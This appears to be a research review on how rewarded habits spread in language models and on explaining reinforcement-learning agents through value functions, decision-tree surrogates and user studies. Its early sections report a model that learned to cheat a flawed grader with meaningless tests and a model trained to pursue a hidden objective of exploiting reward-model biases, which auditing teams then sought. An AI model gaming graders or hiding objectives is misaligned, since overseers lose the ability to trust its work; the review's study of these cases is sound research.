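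OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. Answers with goblins entered this data, and the next model learned the habit directly from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

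OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI gave its coding tool Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward strengthened the habit, although OpenAI reports no experiment that trained the same model with and without that reward. The reward doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes. It also can't by itself account for the goblins in ordinary conversations or in GPT-5.5, since someone who understood the reward perfectly would have expected more goblins only from the Nerdy personality.

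### Why a rewarded habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread under controlled conditions. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning to teach two small language models to mention goblins, and varied the training system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with others. When a model was trained under a playful-mentor prompt, its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

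This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, even though Nerdy was also a playful mentor, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points while OpenAI compared relative increases. If a habit rises from 1% to 60% under one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.6% under others, it becomes sixty times more common under all of them but remains rare outside the first.

Across 120 trained models and four behaviors, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. Earlier training also affected how far habits spread. After a model had learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, sycophancy it later learned under other prompts also spread more widely, and the average gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Companies train models in many stages, so how far a rewarded habit spreads may depend on stages that had nothing to do with the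 reward.

The same study shows how much the penalty can change what a reward produces. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a flawed automatic grader, which gave full marks to any solution that came with its own meaningless test. They compared no penalty, the usual penalty for drifting under the training prompt, and a penalty for drifting only when the system prompt was absent:

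| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward, penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Reward, penalty without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The models differ in how much they cheat by more than the variation between runs, while their differences in correct solutions fall within that variation. The same reward produced one model that cheated on half its problems and others that almost never cheated. The cheating required the flaw in the grader, but someone who knew only the grader could not have predicted which model training would produce.

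### Acting on beliefs about reward models

The goblin habit fits Turner's account of reward, in which training strengthens a behavior without the model pursuing reward. A model could also learn what reward models favor and act on that knowledge. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on synthetic documents about supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and left the others out of this training.

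The model also exploited the held-back biases, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. A list of the behaviors that earned reward would therefore have missed part of what the model did. Its beliefs about reward models, which came from the documents, predicted its behavior better.

The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about its training. Three teams found its hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behavior. The fourth team, which could query the model but not see its weights or training data, did not find it.

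Even when a model generalizes to new biases, there is some doubt about its aim. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog consider a model that adopts a certain coding style after learning from documents that its grader prefers it. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like the style, or the documents may only have brought the style to mind. Their remedy is to teach the model that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants the opposite, and see which it follows. In the recipe example, the model would learn that reward models favor chocolate and that the user dislikes it. If it still added chocolate, the grader's supposed preference would be the better explanation.

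## Comparing value functions with surrogate explainers

Many researchers who want a readable account of an agent fit a surrogate to its actions instead of examining its value function. The surrogate is often a decision tree, because a person can follow a tree from top to bottom but can't do the same with a Q-network. The two approaches overlap, because some surrogate methods use the agent's values to determine which of its actions matter.

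### Copying an agent's actions

The simplest way to make a surrogate is to run the agent, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and train a tree to predict the action from the state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why such a copy often does badly when it acts on its own. Suppose a tree errs in 1% of the states the robot visits. If its error rate stayed at 1%, it would make half a mistake on average over a 50-step trip. But a mistake can take the tree to a state the robot never visited, such as the very edge of the ramp, which is missing from the training data. If the tree is wrong at every step after its first mistake, it makes about 11 mistakes per trip on average. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the trip's length.

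Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the places the copy reaches:

1. Train a tree on states from the agent's own runs.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new tree on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

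Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train capable imitators rather than to explain behavior. They taught a program to steer in a kart-racing game by copying a human, and to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planner. When the goal is explanation, the states DAgger adds let the tree learn what the agent would do after unusual events, but the tree also needs extra branches for states the agent rarely visits.

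### Weighting mistakes by Q-values

Basic DAgger counts every disagreement with the agent equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

which is the most that a single wrong action could cost there. At the junction, a robot that always takes the better route has a V of 4, and the worse route is worth 3, so the weight is 1. At the point on the ramp where a wrong turn causes 20 points of damage, the weight is about 20. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so an example from that point is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one from the junction.

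On the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21, this made the trees much smaller:

| Score reached | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

A VIPER tree depends on the Q-function, including its errors. If the robot's Q-function estimated that the wrong turn loses 0.5 points instead of 20, the tree might get that turn wrong while matching the robot nearly everywhere else. For policies trained without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. If a PPO robot takes the ramp 75% of the time, the junction's weight is the logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or 1.1. This weight measures how strongly the policy prefers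 the ramp, not the expected reward.

The weighting is designed to produce a surrogate that performs well, which is not quite the same as one that explains the agent. Bastani and colleagues use an example much like the following to prove that the two aims can conflict. A robot starts in the middle of a long hallway. A side door near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The agent goes left and takes the door. One surrogate always goes left, so it matches the agent in every state except at the door, but it goes past the door and earns nothing. Another always goes right, so it differs from the agent almost everywhere but earns 29.5. The second surrogate loses less value and is the better choice of controller, even though it matches a smaller share of the agent's actions. Someone who wants to know where the agent goes would learn more from the first.

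The Pong tree and its agent also had different inputs. The agent, a DQN, received screen images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. The tree's conditions are therefore easy to understand, but they can't be literal steps in the DQN's computation.

In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, as did the network it came from. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball, though the original network did not fail there. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a flaw the network didn't have. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node, which improved its play but didn't make it a better explanation of the network.

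### Local surrogates and Rudin's objection

Other surrogates approximate a model only near a single decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, which works with any model. LIME samples inputs similar to the one being explained, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with few terms to the results. Features with large coefficients count as important.

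*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the sampling makes these explanations uncertain. They also depend on the choice of neighborhood. With an urgent parcel, the delivery robot takes the ramp as long as its chance of slipping is below 20%, and today the chance is 10%. If LIME samples chances between 5% and 15%, the robot takes the ramp every time, so the formula gives ice a coefficient of zero. If it samples between 0% and 40%, the robot changes route in half the samples, so ice appears important. Fitting the formula to the difference between the two Q-values would avoid this problem. The difference is 2 − 10p, where p is the chance of slipping, so the coefficient is −10 for both ranges.

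Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm, and that developers should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. This advice is appealing in the case of the Pong tree, which plays as well as the network and could be deployed in its place. The tree would then be the agent, so reading it would give a faithful explanation of the agent's behavior.

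This isn't always possible. When Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a PPO policy for the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Rudin's objection also applies to value functions, because even if a DQN's values determine its actions, the network that computes them remains opaque. Lin and colleagues' agents, which calculate their values from named predictions, come closer to what Rudin recommends, although a network still produces the predictions.

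### High fidelity with poor returns

A surrogate that matches most of an agent's actions can still earn far less or far more reward than the agent. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER, a method that handled only two actions, to Atari games with up to 18. Their version computes Shapley values for each state's features and groups similar results into one cluster per action. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state near the boundary between them and records the agent's action there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so each surrogate for that game learned from only 36 examples.

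One of these surrogates, a logistic regression for a PPO agent, matched 82.9% of the agent's actions but played poorly. A decision tree for a DQN in the game Road Runner matched only 54.7% of its actions but scored higher than the DQN.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary states and fitted surrogates to every state the agents visited. The two measures still disagreed for a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft:

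| Surrogate | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The logistic regression's return was about twice the agent's. It may be a good controller, but its formula might not explain the agent's bad landings. The tree's lower return shows how quickly disagreements add up. If each action matched independently with a probability of 78%, the chance of matching ten in a row would be 8%. Qian and colleagues didn't use DAgger, so their surrogates had no examples of how the agent would recover from a surrogate's mistakes.

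Linear regression did far worse, with a return of −1,471% of the agent's. It treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. Firing the left engine is action 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

A fidelity of 100% can also be uninformative. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf matches it perfectly but doesn't explain why the agent chose that action or what would make it choose another. It therefore helps to report how often the agent takes its most common action. If the delivery robot takes the ramp on 90% of its trips, a surrogate that always outputs "ramp" has a fidelity of 90% at the junction.

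A reported fidelity score may not apply to the tree that people read. Qian and colleagues display their trees cut to three levels but report fidelity and return for the full trees. Their Ms. Pac-Man trees also split on 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a reader can follow a typical condition, such as feature 13 being at most 0.81, without knowing what feature 13 represents.

A surrogate that predicts an agent's actions well may still not reveal the agent's reasons. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to train a surrogate decision tree, then had GPT-4 turn each state's path through the tree into a written explanation. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew what each one was trying to do. In a sample of 20 situations where search-and-rescue agents that prioritized exploring were pursuing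 a long-term goal, the explanations identified the general strategy 90% of the time but the specific goal only 25% of the time. Given the same paths, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly 95% of the time. Participants in a user study also predicted the agents' actions more accurately with these explanations, so explanations can help with prediction even if they often get the goal wrong.

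### The same tests for three explainers

A fair comparison would apply the same tests to a Q-function that chooses the actions, a critic that only helped with training, and a surrogate. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows light ice whenever the parcel was urgent and heavy ice whenever it was routine. The robot takes the ramp only when the ice is light. A surrogate tree that splits on parcel urgency and outputs "ramp" for urgent parcels matches every logged action.

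When the ice is light and the parcel is routine, the robot takes the ramp, but the tree outputs "corridor". The tree is also wrong when the ice is heavy and the parcel is urgent. If the robot chooses by comparing Q-values, those values correctly predict its choice in both cases. If it has a separate policy, its critic may be wrong, because the critic and the policy can generalize differently to combinations absent from their training data.

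The last test is to overwrite the explainer's own contents and see whether the robot's behavior changes to match. In general, the results would be:

| Test | Q-function that chooses actions | Critic used only in training | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it indicate the agent's action in familiar states? | Yes, except during exploration | Only where the policy agrees with it | As often as its fidelity indicates |
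| Does it do so in altered states? | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain, and worse if the training data had no similar states |
| Does overwriting it change the action? | Yes, if the ranking changes | No | No |

No study cited here runs all three tests on all three explainers for the same agent. The entries are based on how each explainer works and on separate experiments, such as one in which the CoinRun agent ran through a wall even though its critic's value dropped on the other side.

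The acting Q-function does so well partly because it is the agent. It predicts the action in an altered state only if someone runs the network on that state. A person who has seen the values 4 and 3 at today's junction can't tell from them what the robot will do in heavier ice. The tree gives that person a rule for new situations, though the rule may be wrong. A better comparison would therefore give people each explainer and measure how well they predict the agent's actions in altered states and after interventions. This would test how much of each explainer's faithfulness carries over to people's predictions.

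A surrogate can still suggest causes worth testing. If the tree splits on the parcel, an engineer can run the robot with a different parcel, without changing the ice, and one trial would show that the tree's rule is wrong.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers don't agree on how to score faithfulness, and the choice can decide which explanation wins. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that rate or select a model's inputs. They prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

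- *Sufficiency* is how far the model's score for its output falls when it receives only the inputs that the explanation cites. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when it receives everything except those inputs. Higher is better.
- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the changes in score that an explanation predicts and the changes that occur when the inputs vary. Lower is better.

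To see how the first two can conflict, suppose the delivery robot has two ice sensors and a battery gauge. Its probability of taking the ramp is 0.1, plus 0.5 if at least one sensor detects light ice, plus 0.3 if the battery is low. Today both sensors detect light ice and the battery is low, so the probability is 0.9. One explanation cites the first ice sensor and another cites the battery:

| Input cited | Probability with only this input | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
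|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ice sensor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Battery | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The ice sensor is the better explanation by sufficiency, because on its own it accounts for more of the probability than the battery does. The battery is better by comprehensiveness, because the second ice sensor makes up for the loss of the first. Both measurements are correct, since sufficiency measures the effect of keeping only one input and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing it.

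Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: how to interpret the explanation, which other inputs to test it on, and how to combine the results into one score. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. In the United States, for example, lenders that reject a loan application must state their principal reasons, so the rules for those notices help determine what counts as accurate.

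Their proof doesn't cover surrogates for agents, but the hallway example shows the same kind of reversal. Fidelity weights every state equally, whereas VIPER's loss weights each state by how bad a mistake there could be. A safety inspector would probably prefer VIPER's loss, since one missed turn on the ramp matters more than many harmless detours, but a colleague who has to walk around the robot all day might prefer fidelity.

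### Keeping only claims that pass a test

Another recent proposal is to test individual claims in an explanation by running the agent. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a system in which a language model drafts an explanation using tools such as Shapley values. FAX then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones. If the draft attributes an action to the agent's need for iron, FAX can edit the game so that the agent already has iron and check whether the action changes. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits claims it couldn't settle or marks them as uncertain.

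They evaluated FAX on three agents that play Crafter, one seeking diamonds, one hoarding items and one avoiding fights. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do in edited states, and the researchers ran the agent to see which were right:

| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
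| Written explanation without tests | 17% | 0.99 |
| Written explanation after self-reflection | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Without tests, the explanations were almost perfectly fluent, but fewer than one in five of their predictions came true. Running the agent more than doubled that share, while asking the language model to reflect on its own draft hardly helped.

Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. The predictions also came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation with simpler claims faced easier tests. The evaluation edits states, which is also how FAX selects claims, so it favors the kind of claim that FAX retains. These tests can show that iron affects the action, but not that the agent assigns a high value to iron. Checking a claim about values would also require overwriting the value in an agent that uses it.

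Kim and colleagues also found a weakness in common tests that use tables of data, such as predicting a familiar yes-or-no outcome. A language model can do well on these tests by knowing the right answer to the task, without learning anything about the model being explained. People could likewise predict a competent agent's actions by working out what they would do themselves.

### When reward bars help people

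*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* is a good test of whether faithful values help people, because its agent chose its attacks by adding up the values shown to participants as reward bars. The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw only the game, another also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and the last saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's next attack before seeing the explanation for it, so they could benefit only by applying what they had learned from earlier explanations.

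At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The scoring may have favored the bars somewhat. One of the four main ideas that earned credit was that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the researchers had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned maximizing the score, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars also revealed subtler traits, such as the agent's "paranoia" about friendly damage.

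Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next and didn't improve over time. In four decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. In two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. In one of these, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health was crucial to that choice, but the bars showed only the expected rewards, not what those rewards depended on.

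Seeing both explanations sometimes made people worse at predicting the agent's actions. In three decisions, the group with both had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. In one of these, people without explanations could correctly guess that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen. At every decision, the group with both was also delayed by more than the separate delays from maps and bars added together. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

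### Using Q-values to choose what people see

Explaining every decision isn't practical in a long task, so someone has to choose which moments to show. A method from 2018 called HIGHLIGHTS makes this choice with Q-values. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and gives each state an importance of

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The summary holds a fixed number of states, each stored with a short clip of what happened before and after it. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that state. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, so that the clips don't all show the same kind of event.

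For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this importance equals VIPER's weight. The junction scores 1 and the dangerous point on the ramp about 20, so a short summary would show the ramp. In the original study, people watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that these viewers judged the agents' relative skill better than people who saw other kinds of summary.

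HIGHLIGHTS will tend to leave out moments when the agent doesn't recognize a danger, because the agent will give similar values to the safe and the fatal action. A user who wants to know where the agent is likely to fail may therefore need clips chosen another way, such as by how much the actions' real outcomes differ.

Septon and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars in two studies, one with a highway driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Pac-Man (159). Participants saw important or randomly sampled moments, shown either as still images with reward bars or as videos without them. They then judged which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it had no preference.

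For Pac-Man, the researchers measured importance as the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Using the worst action instead would have been misleading because the game has redundant actions that the agents often ignore and that always have low values.

Reward bars significantly improved people's judgments in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. Overall, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference, but it seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close. These are the success rates for a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and for a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills:

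| What participants saw | Driving agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Videos of important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Videos of random moments | 18% | 12% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants did no better than that for the Pac-Man agent with any of the explanations. The confidence intervals were wide, and those for the two groups with bars overlapped considerably.

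Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to say which reward an agent preferred and the bars displayed its values for those same rewards. Neither this study nor the earlier one with reward bars included a surrogate, so they don't show whether people would have learned as much from a small tree.

People also didn't feel much better informed. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every group. In the Pac-Man study, both were higher with any of the explanations than with random videos. People who saw reward bars judged the agents more accurately than people who saw videos of important moments, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

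### Contrasts and small trees

An explanation that compares the ramp with the corridor is *contrastive*, because it explains a choice relative to an alternative. People often explain things this way, so contrasts might make an agent's overall behavior easier to understand. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with decision trees for moving through a maze. A complete tree gave an action at every leaf. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, whose simple strategy participants had memorized, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice.

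Participants were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. They also found the complete tree easier when it was small. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was much smaller than the complete one. The researchers suspect that keeping Alice's strategy in mind takes extra effort. They excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people comfortable with such trees.

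This is only weak evidence against explaining a single choice by comparing values. Someone who sees a value of 4 for the ramp and 3 for the corridor can compare them without having to remember another policy. The study also used randomly generated rules, not trained agents, so there were no values to compare.

It does show how useful a surrogate can be under nearly ideal conditions. The trees matched the policies in at least 99% of sampled states, and participants predicted the next move correctly 72% to 92% of the time, depending on the type and size of the trees. But these trees had at most ten leaves, while the VIPER tree that played Pong perfectly had 769 nodes.
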